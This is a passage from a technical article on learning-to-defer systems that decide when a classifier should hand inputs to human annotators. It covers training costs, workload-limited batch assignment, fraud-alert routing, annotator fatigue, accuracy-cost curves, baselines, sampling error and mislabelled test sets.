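$$\beta \, \Bigl[ \max\bigl(0, \; \varepsilon - \bar g_{\text{classifier}} \bigr) \Bigr]^2 ,$$

where $\bar g_{\text{classifier}}$ is the average probability that the gating network gives to using the classifier alone. The weight $\beta$ grows during training, so the network can explore freely at first but has to meet the target by the end. Every other option buys exactly one label, so a target of 60% allows about 0.4 labels per input. The target doesn't distinguish between a cheap annotator and an expensive one.

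The penalty controls an average probability, which can differ from the share of inputs that the classifier decides. If the gating network gave the classifier a probability of 0.4 and each of two annotators 0.3 on every image, the average would be 0.4, but the classifier would decide every image. On Galaxy Zoo, the average probabilities on the test images matched the targets.

Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than five competing methods at nearly every share on six datasets, but CIFAR-10H is not among them. They also removed options to see which ones mattered. These are the average accuracies over all classifier-only shares:

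| Options available | Galaxy Zoo | MiceBone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone or one annotator alone | 92.37% | 84.05% |
| Classifier alone or combined with one annotator | 92.80% | 84.45% |
| All of them | 93.57% | 85.27% |

On Chaoyang, CL2DC learned to choose the pathologist who is right about 99% of the time, but a fixed rule to always ask that person would have done the same without training. The CIFAR-100 experiment is a better test. Each of its simulated specialists was reliable on about a third of the groups of classes and wrong half the time on the rest. Adding a third specialist raised accuracy considerably because the team then covered every group. Adding more, up to 50 in total, made little difference.

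CL2DC sends each input to at most one annotator. Liu and colleagues cite a two-stage method from 2025 that defers to the top $k$ annotators instead of one, but the $k$ annotators with the highest individual scores aren't necessarily the best group.

### What training costs

A trained system needs each annotator's answers to thousands of inputs. A radiologist reading 50 examinations an hour, the rate in the mammography trial, would need 1,000 hours to label 50,000 training images. The training-free rule of Bary and colleagues needs 1,500 labels per annotator, which would take 30 hours at the same rate.

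Missing answers are a particular problem for the softmax loss because, like wrong answers, they add no term to it. A CIFAR-10H worker who is right 95% of the time but has labelled only 2% of the photographs would therefore look like someone who is right on 1.9% of them. With separate outputs, training can leave out the terms for missing answers, so each annotator's estimate depends only on the inputs that person labelled. Montreuil and colleagues fill in the missing answers anyway, and leave incomplete labels and annotators who change or become unavailable to later work. Another option is the second model from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, which predicts where the annotator will err.

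Changing the team can also require retraining. In the softmax design, a new annotator needs a new output, which changes the shares of all the others, so the whole final layer must be retrained. With separate outputs, only the new output would need training, on the newcomer's answers, and the rest of the network could stay fixed. LECOMH and LECODU can work with a new annotator without retraining, but only if that person makes roughly the same mistakes as the others.

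### When to train and when to use confusion matrices

Training is worth considering if annotators differ in ways that a confusion matrix can't capture. Designers can check this on a few hundred labelled inputs by splitting each class into inputs the classifier is confident about and inputs it is unsure about, then comparing each annotator's accuracy on the two groups. If accuracy is about the same on both, or falls by the same amount for every annotator, the trained model has little to learn about whom to ask.

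Whether training saves money also depends on the number of future inputs. If training takes 48,500 more labels per annotator than confusion matrices do, and lowers the total cost by the price of 0.05 labels per input, a system with one annotator has to process 970,000 inputs before training pays for itself. A photo site may get that many in a day, while a hospital department may not get that many in ten years.

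Confusion matrices work better for small samples and for teams whose members or prices change often. They also make merging several people's answers easy. If there are enough labels to learn differences within classes, two-stage training with a separate output for each annotator is the safest way to start, because it keeps the existing classifier and gives probabilities that the cost formulas can use directly. The trained system should then have to beat both a confidence threshold and the product rule on held-out inputs, with the same number of labels.

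## Respecting workloads and following changes in accuracy

Every rule so far picks an annotator for each input without considering how much work that person already has, so an annotator who is slightly better than the others on most inputs gets nearly all of them. Moriyama and colleagues saw this when four people and a language model labelled tweets with one of four emojis. One of the people, annotator 4, was right 48% of the time, the language model 44%, and the other three people 33% to 38%. Each of the five was supposed to label at most 90 of the 450 test tweets. A standard deferral model sent all 450 to annotator 4. An older method, which estimates accuracy from similar tweets, sent annotator 4 about four times the limit.

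### Assigning a whole batch

An obvious fix is to give each input to the best annotator who still has room, but this uses up the best person's time on whatever arrives first. Suppose Dana and Eli can each label two of four photographs, and these are their chances of being right:

| Photograph | Dana | Eli | Dana's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
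| 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the photographs are assigned in order of arrival, Dana gets the first two and Eli the last two, for an average of 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.50 = 2.95 correct labels. If they swap, the average rises to 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.85 = 3.50, which cuts the expected errors from 1.05 to 0.50. Dana labelling all four would give 3.60, so the limit on her time reduces the average by only 0.10 correct labels if she gets the last two photographs.

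Dana should get the two photographs on which her lead over Eli is largest, because the total is always Eli's accuracy summed over all four (2.85) plus her lead on the two she labels. We don't have to check all six ways of splitting the photographs. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) say in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that an analyst who is better than everyone else should get only the hardest cases, where the others are most likely to err. That is nearly right, but giving Dana a very hard photograph adds nothing to the total if both she and Eli can only guess.

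For larger teams, let $p_{ia}$ be the chance that option $a$ is right on input $i$, where the options are the annotators and the classifier. Let $e_{ia}$ be 1 if input $i$ goes to option $a$ and 0 otherwise, and let $H_a$ be the most inputs that $a$ can take. The problem is then

$$\max_e \sum_i \sum_a p_{ia}\, e_{ia} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_a e_{ia} = 1 \text{ for each } i, \qquad \sum_i e_{ia} \le H_a \text{ for each } a .$$

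The classifier has no limit on how many inputs it can take. If labels have prices, $p_{ia} - c_a/C$ replaces $p_{ia}$. Ordinary linear programming solves this problem exactly, because at least one of its best solutions never splits an input between people. The problem becomes much harder if some inputs take two minutes and others twenty, because people's limits are then in hours instead of numbers of inputs.

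We can also find the best assignment by charging a fee for busy people's time and then choosing an annotator for each input separately. With a fee of 0.20 on Dana, her values fall to 0.75, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.65, so Eli gets the first two photographs and Dana gets the last two. Any fee between 0.05 and 0.30 gives the same assignment. This helps when inputs arrive one at a time, because the system can use a fee calculated from an earlier batch. But the fee has to change whenever staffing does. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves and colleagues reject the fixed cost per annotator that some training losses allow, because people work shifts and take days off.

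### Fraud alerts and nine analysts

Their own system, DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints), has three parts. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud. A second model takes a case and an analyst's identity and estimates the chance that this analyst will decide the case correctly. A solver then assigns each batch, such as a day's alerts, within everyone's limits. (The published formula says to minimise the total chance of being right, but the text makes clear that the solver maximises it.)

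One model covers the whole team, so the training data need to include only one analyst's decision per case, which is what a fraud department normally has. The method applies workload limits only at the last step, so a change in staffing doesn't require retraining. Alves and colleagues also train the classifier separately from the assignment. If they were trained together, the classifier could fail to learn the cases that usually go to people, and it would then do badly on them when those people were away.

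The system weights each training example by the cost of getting it wrong, so that misses count more than false alarms. This is enough when it decides one alert at a time, but not when an analyst can review only some of the alerts. The weighted models estimate what share of the cost at stake an analyst would avoid, and the solver adds up these shares as if every alert had the same amount at stake. Suppose a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 0.057. An alert with a 50% chance of fraud then has $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.057 \approx 0.53$ at stake, and one with a 5% chance has about 0.10. Avoiding the same share of the cost is therefore worth about five times as much on the first alert. Multiplying each estimate by the amount at stake would correct this.

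The tests used a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and nine simulated analysts and the classifier shared the alerts. The analysts' errors depended on the details of each application. Each of the ten had to take about a tenth of the alerts, including the classifier, although it could have handled any number. These are the average costs per 100 alerts, where one missed fraud costs 1:

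| Legitimate applications flagged | False alarms that cost as much as one miss | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

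The paper reports an average saving of 8.4%, close to the 8.8% that these rounded figures give for DeCCaF over the one-vs-all system. The figures give a saving of about 13% over random assignment. In the first row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 56% of the test variations. When misses were that expensive, the model of the analysts was worse than a coin toss at ranking their decisions by the chance of being right.

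Alves and colleagues take the results as evidence for modelling the analysts together, but some or most of the saving may come from assigning the whole batch at once, as in the example with Dana and Eli. The one-vs-all system, which models each analyst separately, ranked decisions about equally well. It also assigned alerts differently, giving each one to the highest-scoring analyst with room left. Testing the joint model with this simpler assignment rule would show how much of the saving comes from assigning the whole batch at once.

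### People and a language model in one pool

Moriyama and colleagues solve the same kind of problem using accuracies they estimate from confusion matrices and a classifier. They treat their language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as a fifth annotator with its own matrix. They tried giving every annotator an equal number of tweets, and they also tried capping the amount spent on each annotator.

| Method | Equal shares | Spending limits |
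|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 39% | 39% |
| Linear programming with each annotator's past accuracy | 39% | 44% |
| Linear programming with an estimate for each tweet | 42% | 45% |
| Deferral model, ignoring the limits | 48% | 48% |

When every annotator labels exactly a fifth of the tweets, assigning tweets by past accuracy can't do better than assigning them at random. An annotator's past accuracy is the same number for every tweet, so every possible assignment has the same predicted total. Only estimates that differ between tweets can help. Here, such estimates raised accuracy by three points, which is modest evidence from 450 tweets. The one-point lead under spending limits could easily be due to chance.

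The annotators differ enough for assignment to matter. On tweets with the third emoji, the language model was right 65% of the time and annotator 4 only 27%. If the system knew each tweet's true emoji, and the four emojis were equally common, the best assignment with equal shares would be right about 52% of the time, more than annotator 4 achieves alone. A system with that knowledge wouldn't need labels, but the gap between 42% and 52% suggests that the weak part is the classifier's guess about each tweet rather than the workload limits.

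Giving the language model an equal share of the tasks is artificial, since a program doesn't get tired. In practice, only the people would need a limit on their number of tasks, and the language model would have a price. Computing time is not an obstacle, since with ten annotators the solver took about 20 seconds for 10,000 inputs and under five minutes for 100,000.

### Queues

A hospital can't always wait for a full batch of scans before assigning the first one. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) assigns tasks in sequence, learning what each agent is good at while using a queue to keep each agent's workload within a long-run limit. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also accounts for waiting time. A deferred case joins the experts' queue, and the system learns its label only after an expert has dealt with it. Whether to defer therefore depends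 on how many cases are already waiting, so a doubtful scan may be worth deferring when the queue is short but not when forty others are ahead of it.

### Accuracy that changes during a session

Workload can also change a person's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as a function of how much work someone has done so far, so that it rises while they settle in and falls as they tire. The system receives this running total along with each input, and training keeps the share of deferred inputs between two bounds. With bounds of 55% and 65%, the classifier decides about 40% of inputs alone.

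Evidence that annotators' accuracy changes within a session is hard to interpret. Mou and colleagues split each CIFAR-10H worker's 200 photographs into a first and second half, in the order the worker saw them. Of the 2,571 workers, 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half, and nine of those 18 had passed the attention checks. Other workers did well on the same photographs, so the photographs were not unusually hard.

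Some falls this large will happen by chance, though, because each half has only 100 photographs. A worker with a constant accuracy of 95% has about a 0.04% chance of making at least 11 more mistakes in the second half than in the first. If all 2,571 workers had this accuracy, we would expect one such fall. But the chance rises to 0.7% for a worker with 90% accuracy, 1.9% at 85% and 3.2% at 80%. The workers' accuracies average 94.9%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If they follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, we should expect about eight falls of more than 10 points even if nobody's accuracy changed.

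This estimate is rough, and would be lower if a few people clicking at random caused much of the spread. Still, chance could explain a good part of the 18, and perhaps most of the nine who passed the checks, since a steady worker at 85% would normally recognise the obvious pictures they used. Counting the workers who improved by more than 10 points would be one way to test this, but Mou and colleagues don't give that count. Chance produces as many rises as falls, so a much larger number of falls would be evidence of fatigue or boredom.

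Changes in accuracy are clearer in a few individual records. Worker 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy around the 100th to 120th photographs and then recovered fully. Someone who is normally right 90% of the time would essentially never drop that far by chance.

### A system that knows the time

Mou and colleagues compress each session into 50 steps and train two systems that can change their deferral rule along the way. One has a separate deferral output for every step. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, and also receives whether the annotator's last known answer was right. It gets this feedback only for photographs that it deferred. These are the accuracies with simulated annotators who follow three real workers' curves:

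| Worker | Ignores time | One output per step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38% | 93.83% | 93.70% | 93.34% |
| 1004 | 91.51% | 93.52% | 93.66% | 93.62% |
| 54 | 93.93% | 94.86% | 94.84% | 94.80% |

Feedback adds at most 0.36 points. Nearly all of the gain comes from the training data, where the simulated annotator goes through the same decline at the same steps as in the test. In effect, the training data contain advance information that worker 454 will stop paying attention after about 120 photographs. Nobody has that information about a new worker. The replay of real answers, in which the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, doesn't remove this advantage, because the training curves came from the same 200 answers.

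The test in which the annotator departs from the expected curve is a better guide to practice. When accuracy fell by a further 15 points for five steps, the recurrent network's lead during those steps shrank from 3.33 to 2.43 points for worker 454, from 2.15 to 0.74 for worker 1004, and from 0.90 to 0.15 for worker 54. Feedback became more useful, adding 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points respectively. Late feedback helps less. On the original curve for worker 454, passing on outcomes only every ten steps cut the gain from feedback from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of outcomes at random cut it to 0.27.

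For chest X-rays, the researchers took the shape of the decline in accuracy from a study of how closely trainee radiologists' reports matched the final versions over a working week. When they scaled it to the accuracy range of real radiologists, the changes were too small to affect any deferral decisions, so they exaggerated the changes and describe the result as a stress test. Accounting for the time of day clearly helped in that test, but the unexaggerated version suggests that a hospital may gain little from it.

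### Learning only from the people asked

A system that learns as it goes doesn't need to know the curve beforehand, but it learns only about the annotators it asks. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* presents an algorithm for this setting, where the available annotators can also change from one input to the next. After each decision, the system learns only whether the answer it used was right. It usually takes the highest-scoring option, but on input $t$ it picks at random among the classes and the available annotators with probability $\gamma_t$.

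In the main theorem, $\gamma_t$ is the smaller of $1/2$ and $t^{-1/3}$, so the system picks at random 10% of the time at input 1,000 and 1% of the time at input 1,000,000. Under the theorem's assumptions, the average extra loss, compared with the best single rule of the same form chosen in hindsight, shrinks at the same rate, $T^{-1/3}$ after $T$ inputs. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many inputs. The falling rate is also a problem if annotators' accuracy keeps changing. After a million inputs, the system hardly ever checks an annotator it has stopped using, even though its old estimate of that annotator's accuracy is most likely to be wrong by then.

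The hardest test used 100,000 news stories and three simulated experts, and accuracy kept rising while the experts' specialities and availability drifted. The CIFAR-10H test had a fixed pool and no drift, so it shows only that the system can learn which annotators are good at what. On photographs with added random noise, the system reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that asked a random annotator whenever the classifier's confidence was below 0.5. But the system requested labels for about 95% of the photographs, and the baseline for only 55%. If an error costs ten times as much as a label, the two cost practically the same per photograph, equivalent to 4.43 labels for the system and 4.41 for the baseline.

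### Checks that work without a model of drift

Most teams can follow changes in accuracy with simpler tools. The most direct is to mix in items with known answers that look like ordinary work. CIFAR-10H's attention checks were deliberately easy, so they caught people who had stopped looking but not people who had become careless with blurred pictures. The number of items matters as well. Suppose an annotator's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, and the system raises an alarm after a set number of mistakes:

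| Known items | Mistakes that raise an alarm | False alarms at 95% accuracy | Falls to 85% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 35% |
| 50 | 7 | 1.2% | 64% |
| 100 | 11 | 1.1% | 90% |

If one item in twenty has a known answer, an annotator must label 2,000 items to answer 100 known ones. Seeding known items therefore detects a ten-point drop in accuracy over weeks in a permanent team, but only a collapse in accuracy within a single crowdsourcing session.

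The second tool is a sliding window, which estimates each confusion matrix from an annotator's most recent answers. A short window reacts quickly but leaves few answers per class. If the window holds 200 answers and an annotator's accuracy suddenly falls from 95% to 75%, the estimate is still around 85% after 100 more answers, and each of ten classes has only about 20 answers. A good compromise is to use the long-run matrix as the prior, with the weight of perhaps ten answers per class, and add only the recent counts to it. This keeps information about the annotator's typical confusions, such as mistaking dogs for cats, while letting the estimate of their overall accuracy change.

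Neither tool helps with people the system no longer asks. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an annotator's accuracy recovers. The remedy is to assign a small, constant share of inputs at random. With 10,000 inputs a day and ten annotators, a share of 2% gives each person 20 random inputs a day, or 100 in a working week. If a random choice is right 10 percentage points less often than the system's usual choice, the overall error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. The random inputs should include the ones with known answers, so that the system can check whether the annotators were right.

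Random assignments also make comparisons between people fair. A good assignment rule gives Dana the photographs that Eli can't label, so in the example they both average 87.5% accuracy, although she is better on every photograph. Alves and colleagues warn that this could damage a skilled analyst's record in routine performance reviews, which is another reason they suggest periodically assigning cases at random.

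## Measuring the team

Most systems can raise their accuracy, up to a point, by asking more people, so an accuracy figure means little unless we also know how much the system spent. Suppose one system is right on 96% of inputs and buys 0.8 labels per input, while another is right on 95% and buys 0.3. The first may be better, or it may just spend more. To find out, we have to run both at several levels of spending.

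### The accuracy-cost curve

Nearly every method has a setting that controls how often it asks, such as a price, a threshold or a budget. Each value of the setting gives one average cost per input and one error rate. Plotting these points with cost on the horizontal axis gives the method's accuracy-cost curve. Showalter and colleagues draw their curves this way, with three runs for each setting.

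In this invented example, the classifier alone errs on 6% of inputs. Merging its probabilities with one person's answer on every input lowers the error rate to 3%. Between these two extremes, a person answers only for the inputs where the classifier is least certain. The last two columns give the total cost per input, in labels, for two error costs.

| Labels per input | Error rate | Error rate when asking about random inputs | Extra labels per extra error avoided | Total cost if an error costs 10 labels | Total cost if an error costs 50 labels |
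|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 6.0% | – | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.6% | 5.7% | 7 | 0.56 | 2.40 |
| 0.2 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 14 | 0.59 | 2.15 |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | 0.73 | 2.05 |
| 1.0 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 200 | 1.30 | 2.50 |

A manager can pick an operating point by moving down the table for as long as avoiding one more error takes fewer labels than an error costs. If an error costs 10 labels, the manager should stop at 0.1 labels per input, and if it costs 50, at 0.4. The middle setting is best for any error cost between 14 and 33 labels, so a manager who knows only a rough range may still be able to choose. The manager should choose the setting on validation inputs and measure it on a separate test set, because picking the best point on the test curve favours settings that did well on those inputs by chance.

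One method dominates another if its error rate is at least as low at every level of spending and lower at some. The dominant method is the better choice whatever an error costs. Often, though, the two methods' curves of error rate against spending cross, for example when one method is good at finding the few worst inputs and the other is good at merging many answers. The better choice then depends on the cost of an error. Small bumps in a curve don't matter, because a system can switch at random between two settings and reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve.

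Mallela and colleagues plot accuracy against cost for PLACO, but each method has only one point per team. They ran the budgeted version at a single budget, so the plot can't show whether it or the greedy version is more accurate for the same money. Comparisons across several budgets also need care when the costs don't match exactly. In their test with changing image quality, Showalter and colleagues pool all runs whose average cost is within 10% of a target. For a target of two labels per image, the pool includes runs that average from 1.8 to 2.2, so one method could spend up to 22% more than another.

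### Baselines and complementarity

A new system should have to beat at least five simple alternatives:

- **The classifier alone.** If this has the lowest total cost, the system shouldn't ask anyone.
- **The best single person, on every input.** This tests whether choosing among people is worth the trouble.
- **The majority vote of everyone.** This shows what the people can do without a classifier, and is usually the most expensive option.
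- **Random choice at equal cost.** The system buys the same number of labels, but for random inputs and from random people.
- **A confidence threshold.** This takes only a few lines of code.

The last two should merge answers the same way as the new system. Otherwise a better merging formula can look like a better rule for deciding when to ask.

Finding the best single person also requires data separate from the test set. Suppose 50 people, each right 95% of the time, have each labelled 200 photographs. The one with the fewest mistakes will have made about four and so will appear 98% accurate, but will still be right 95% of the time on new photographs. A baseline that picks the best person on the test set is therefore too hard to beat, and a system that picks people on the test set looks better than it is.

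"Equal cost" has to mean an equal number of answers. Paat and Shen compare the people their method selects with a random group of the same average size. But everyone has to answer before the selection, so keeping three people out of five takes eight answers, while a random group of three takes three. The comparison shows that the selected people are better than random ones, but not that selecting them is a good use of eight answers.

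A team shows complementarity if it is more accurate than both the classifier alone and the people alone, but "the people alone" can mean one person or the whole group. On CIFAR-10H, Paat and Shen's team of five was 98.48% accurate, better than both the classifier and a single person, but the fair comparison is with five people. If five people were each right 95.24% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right on about 99.9% of photographs. Real people find the same photographs hard, so the true figure is lower, but without it we can't say that this team shows complementarity when compared with five people. On ImageNet-16H, Paat and Shen do compare their system with the majority vote of a team without a classifier, and their system was more accurate.

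Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful system. A hospital may want a system that is only as accurate as two radiologists if it needs just one of them for most scans. A system that beats both the classifier and the people by 0.1 points may spend far more on labels than it saves by avoiding errors.

### Counting every label

Papers usually count the labels a system buys while it runs. They tend to leave out the ones it needed before it could start.

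In the PLACO paper, Mallela and colleagues compare accuracy and cost on CIFAR-10H, using 5,000 photographs to fit the confusion matrices. Their largest team has 15 people, so the matrices take 15 × 5,000 = 75,000 labels. The researchers simulated these answers at no cost, but a real team would have to supply them. The cost in their plots covers only the labels of the people PLACO selects afterwards.

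This omission matters when PLACO is compared with the classifier alone or a majority vote, which need no matrices, but not when it is compared with the older greedy rule, which needs the same ones. Suppose PLACO saves five labels per photograph compared with asking all 15 people. It would then need 15,000 photographs to save the 75,000 labels used to fit the matrices. CIFAR-10H has only 10,000, and half of those went into the fitting. Spread over the other 5,000, the 75,000 labels come to 15 per photograph, as many as asking the whole team about each one.

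In general, if the set-up takes $F$ labels and the system then handles $N$ inputs, the full cost per input is

$$\frac{F}{N} + \text{labels per input} + C \cdot \text{error rate} ,$$

where $C$ is the cost of an error in labels. A curve that includes $F/N$ depends on how long the system will run, so it is best to state $F$ separately and let readers put in their own $N$. The set-up can also be much smaller. With 20 labels per class from each person, the same team would need 3,000 labels and would earn them back after 600 photographs, although the matrices would be rougher and the saving perhaps smaller.

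Trained systems can need even more labels. Montreuil and colleagues use 8,000 CIFAR-10H photographs for training and validation. Most of the answers from their teams of 20 were filled in, and collecting them all from people would have taken 160,000 labels. The finished system asks about 47% of photographs, which saves 0.53 labels per photograph compared with always asking one person. It would have to process about 300,000 photographs to save as many labels as that collection would have used.

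A full account also includes:

- the answers that a method collects only in order to decide whose answers to use
- labels for calibration, for choosing thresholds and for validation
- the cost of establishing the ground truth, which may mean a biopsy or a panel of senior doctors
- items with known answers and random assignments that track people's accuracy
- new matrices or retraining when people join, leave or change
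- the time people spend waiting for a case or reopening one they have already seen.

If the 5,000 photographs were part of the job and needed labels anyway, only the answers they would not otherwise have received count as set-up.

### Headroom

Headroom is the room for improvement that the best cheap option leaves, and CIFAR-10 has almost none. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy from a linear classifier that uses the features of an image model trained without labels. Two other models in the same comparison reach 99.3% and 99.5%. The average CIFAR-10H worker is right on 94.9% of the photographs, so handing every photograph to such a worker would raise the error rate from the best classifier's 0.4% to 5.1%.

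Studies of human-machine teams on CIFAR-10H therefore tend to use much weaker classifiers. Several have accuracy below 90%, and PLACO's reaches only 56.74%. Some studies also lower the accuracy of the human annotators.

The classifier's accuracy limits how much asking annotators can save. Suppose an error costs as much as 10 labels, and an ideal system spots every error and corrects it with one perfect label. Each correction then saves the cost of 9 labels. PLACO's classifier makes 4,326 errors per 10,000 photographs, so the ideal system would save the cost of about 3.9 labels per photograph. A classifier that is 99.6% accurate makes 40 errors, so the most any system could save is the cost of 0.036 labels per photograph, about a hundred times less. With that classifier, asking about every photograph would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than 250 labels, even if the annotators were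 perfect.

A method that finds and fixes many of a weak classifier's errors may not help a strong classifier at all, because the errors that remain are of a different kind. In the 2021 experiments, merging in one human label removed 53% of ResNet-164's errors but only 38% of those of DenseNet, the more accurate network. Two networks are not enough to establish a trend, but we should expect a decline if a stronger classifier's remaining errors are mostly on photographs that people also find hard.

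How researchers weaken a classifier also affects how well a system can do with it. Showalter and colleagues trained theirs on parts of the CIFAR-10 training set with too few examples of some classes. As a result, the accuracy of one classifier varies enormously between classes, though it is about 70% overall. A system can do well with such a classifier just by learning not to rely on it for certain classes. A strong classifier's errors are less likely to follow such a simple pattern.

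The practical remedy is to test with the strongest classifier the system could realistically use, as well as any weaker ones, and to plot a curve for each. If annotators can't improve on the strongest classifier, the dataset is unsuitable for studying when to ask them. Tasks where people have information the classifier lacks, such as a patient's history, are more promising than another set of small photographs.

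### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and small differences in accuracy may be due to which photographs are in it. If a system is right on a share $p$ of $n$ test inputs, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 97.5% on 2,000 photographs, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.975 \times 0.025}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0035 ,$$

or 0.35 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 96.8% to 98.2%, which is wider than many of the differences between published methods.

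Comparing two systems on the same photographs allows a more sensitive test, because photographs that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Let system A make 50 errors on the 2,000 photographs and system B make 60, a difference of 0.5 points. If we ignored the pairing, the standard error of that difference would be 0.52 points. What the paired test gives depends on how many errors the systems share:

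| Errors in common | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a gap this large if the systems were equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 15 | 0.22 points | 4% |
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 0.42 points | 28% |

The probabilities come from McNemar's test, which gives the chance that a fair coin would split the disagreements at least this unevenly. The same two accuracies can be fairly good evidence of a difference or almost none. Readers can't tell which from the accuracies alone, so papers should also publish the two counts of disagreements.

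A system's total cost on a photograph is what it spent on labels plus the cost of its errors. The estimated saving is the average difference between the two systems' total costs on each photograph, and its standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This standard error accounts for the uncertainty in spending and accuracy together.

Montreuil and colleagues draw new annotators for each run but always use the same split of the photographs. The spread between their runs therefore shows how much the result depends on who is in the team, not on which 2,000 photographs are in the test set. At 96% accuracy, the photographs alone contribute a standard error of 0.44 points, and averaging over more teams doesn't reduce it. With 20 people, their system beats the next best by 0.5 points, or about ten photographs.

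Detecting small gains requires a large test set. If one system is right and the other wrong on 1% of photographs, a difference of 0.2 points in accuracy reaches two standard errors only with about 10,000 photographs. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 in total, so testing on all of them would leave none for fitting the matrices.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Some of the official CIFAR-10 test labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag 275 suspicious labels among the 10,000 and showed each photograph to five crowd workers. For 54 photographs, or 0.54%, fewer than three of the five agreed with the official label. A majority agreed on the program's alternative for only 18 of these. For most of the other 36, no answer had a majority, so those photographs may be too unclear to label.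 Nobody checked the labels the program didn't flag, so 54 is a lower bound.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, finds that 0.8% of the official labels differ from the most common CIFAR-10H answer. The crowd can also be wrong about a 32-by-32-pixel picture, but the two figures together suggest that 11 to 16 labels in a test set of 2,000 are doubtful, which is more than the ten photographs that separate A from B in the example above.

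These errors can favour classifiers over people. A person who correctly labels a mislabelled photograph is marked wrong, while a classifier that has learned the training annotators' habits may repeat the wrong label and be marked right. At 99.6% accuracy, a classifier disagrees with 40 of the official labels, while the crowd disagrees with about 80, so there are at least 40 photographs where the classifier gives the official label and the crowd rejects it. Such cases may account for some of the classifier's apparent lead over people. Northcutt and colleagues similarly found that larger networks reproduced more of the wrong labels than smaller ones. Correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the networks they tested on CIFAR-10, but they calculate that the smaller VGG-11 would overtake VGG-19 if the share of mislabelled photographs rose by five percentage points.

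Wrong labels are most common among the photographs that matter most to a team, those that the classifier gets wrong. Guo looked at photographs that whole groups of strong classifiers got wrong. The strictest criteria for selecting them left between 13 and 36 photographs, and about half had a wrong label. A person who answers correctly on such a photograph can lower the team's score, because the answer is compared with the wrong label.

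Comparing two systems requires relabelling only the photographs on which their final labels differ, usually a few dozen. When both give a photograph the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so it can't affect the comparison. Several careful people should do the relabelling without seeing which system gave which answer. Estimating each system's absolute accuracy also requires relabelling a random sample of the remaining photographs.

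ImageNet has this problem too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that the errors carried over into test sets derived from it. ImageNet-16H also takes its images from ImageNet, but its 16 broad classes should hide many of the errors, such as a confusion between two breeds of dog.

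Scoring against the annotators' consensus removes the dependence on official labels, but it makes the majority vote of all the annotators right by definition. No team can then be more accurate than the people alone, so complementarity is impossible. Consensus scoring also favours any person whose vote helped decide the consensus, especially in a pool of three or five. A fair measure of one person's accuracy uses the consensus of the others.

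### Faults and their signs

Average accuracy can hide a class on which the team does much worse. If ten classes are equally common and the team is right on 99.5% of nine classes and 79.5% of the tenth, its overall accuracy is 97.5%. An evaluation should therefore also report the error rate and the number of labels for each class. These per-class figures are noisier than the average. With 200 test photographs of the weak class, the standard error of the 79.5% is almost 3 points.

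The other common faults also leave signs that a reader can look for:

| Fault | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Test answers leak into the confusion matrices or the choice of the best person | The system almost always finds someone who is right, even among people with few labels | Refit everything on photographs outside the test set |
| Random prices | Excellent people often cost less than poor ones | Repeat the test with equal prices, and with prices that rise with accuracy |
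| Independent simulated errors | Accuracy keeps climbing towards 100% as the team grows, and people are rarely wrong together | Within each class, compare how often two people are both wrong with the product of their error rates, then replay real answers |
| Averages that hide weak classes | Overall accuracy rises while one class gets worse | Report errors and labels for each class, weighted by the cost of each kind of error |
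| Missing set-up labels | The cost starts with the first test photograph | Add the labels for fitting and validation, and work out the break-even point |
| A weak classifier | The classifier is far below the best published accuracy for the dataset | Repeat the test with the strongest classifier available |
| Settings chosen on the test set | Each method appears only at its best point | Choose on validation data and show the whole curve |
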